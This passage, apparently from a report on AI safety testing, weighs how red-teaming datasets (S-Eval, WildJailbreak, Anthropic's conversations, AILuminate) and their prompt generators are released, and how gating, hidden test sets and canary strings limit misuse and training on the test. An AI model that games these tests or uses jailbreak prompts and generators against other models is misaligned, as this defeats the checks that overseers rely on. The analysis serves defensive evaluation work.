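S-Eval is the most open of the recent test sets, although its public version includes only a few high-risk prompts. The licence lets people share and adapt the prompts for non-commercial purposes, but a disclaimer on the same page forbids changing or distributing them without permission. Yuan and colleagues also prohibit any commercial use, which may prevent a company from testing its own chatbot with the prompts but won't stop a criminal from using them. The page doesn't list the generator among the releases.

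WildJailbreak pairs its harmful prompts with safe answers because the responses are examples for a model to imitate. The dataset therefore lacks the harmful answers that are usually the most dangerous part of such a release. The planned access terms covered only the dataset, but Ai2, the research institute behind the project, also lists two safety-trained models and the code, which is on GitHub. Someone denied access to the dataset could use the code to make similar prompts. The code is also more useful to an attacker than the dataset because it can produce new prompts.

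Anthropic published whole conversations, including the harmful replies. It hoped that openness would help researchers agree on norms, practices and technical standards for red teaming, which hardly existed in 2022. In the notes with the data, Anthropic warns against training chatbots directly on the conversations, because the resulting models would probably be harmful. The replies came from models far weaker than today's, so they probably contain little that would help a criminal now. Publishing the same kind of record for a 2026 model would be much riskier.

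AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official grading. Developers can therefore see what kind of prompts to expect without seeing the ones used for grading.

### What the safeguards reduce, and what they cost

Gated access makes people log in, accept terms or explain their purpose before they can download a dataset. It deters casual misuse and gives the owner a list of users to contact if something goes wrong. It also reduces accidental training on the test, because web crawlers don't submit access forms. But users can lie about their purpose, and one approved user can post a copy elsewhere. Sokhansanj notes that copies of models on Hugging Face often lack the login that the original developer required, and the same could happen to datasets. Gating also delays honest researchers,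 especially those without a university or company to vouch for them.

Publishing prompts without the harmful responses does more to reduce the retraining risk, and it spares readers the worst material. The protection is incomplete, because uncensored models can write harmful text of their own. Outsiders also can't check how the judge scored the withheld responses. They could send the prompts to the target models again, but companies retire old models, and the same model may answer differently the second time. A compromise is to publish the prompts, scores and safe responses, and let reviewers request the rest.

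Withholding the generator limits the supply of new prompts. This makes sense for a helpful-only model, which could do far more than write questions. The benefit is modest for a small tuned model, because thousands of uncensored models are already public, though few have been trained on experts' examples. Withholding the generator also hinders research. Without the weights of S-Eval's generator, outsiders who want prompts for a new risk have to send their suggestions to Yuan and colleagues and wait. They also cannot run the experiment that would separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of teaching the task.

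A hidden test set is the best protection against training on the test, and comparing scores on the public and hidden prompts can reveal whether such training has happened. If a model responds safely to 96% of 1,000 public prompts and 90% of 1,000 hidden ones, the six-point gap has a margin of error of about two points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts of each kind, the margin is seven points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison is fair only if the team divides the prompts at random before publishing any.

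Hidden prompts have weaknesses too. Outsiders can't check the labels, so they have to trust the organisation that runs the test. Testing a closed model usually means sending the prompts to its developer's computers, where the developer could save them. If the same generator wrote the hidden and public prompts, a model can do well on both and still fail elsewhere. This happened to Rainbow Teaming's retrained target model when the researchers ran a new search.

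The easiest safeguard is a canary, a long random string that a dataset's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and leave out the files that contain it. If a finished model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on at least one of the files. A canary can't prevent deliberate cheating, because anyone can delete it, and people usually leave it out when they copy prompts into another dataset. It also can't show whether training on the files changed the model's score. To check that, a tester can reword the public prompts without changing the requests and see whether the model does worse on the new versions.
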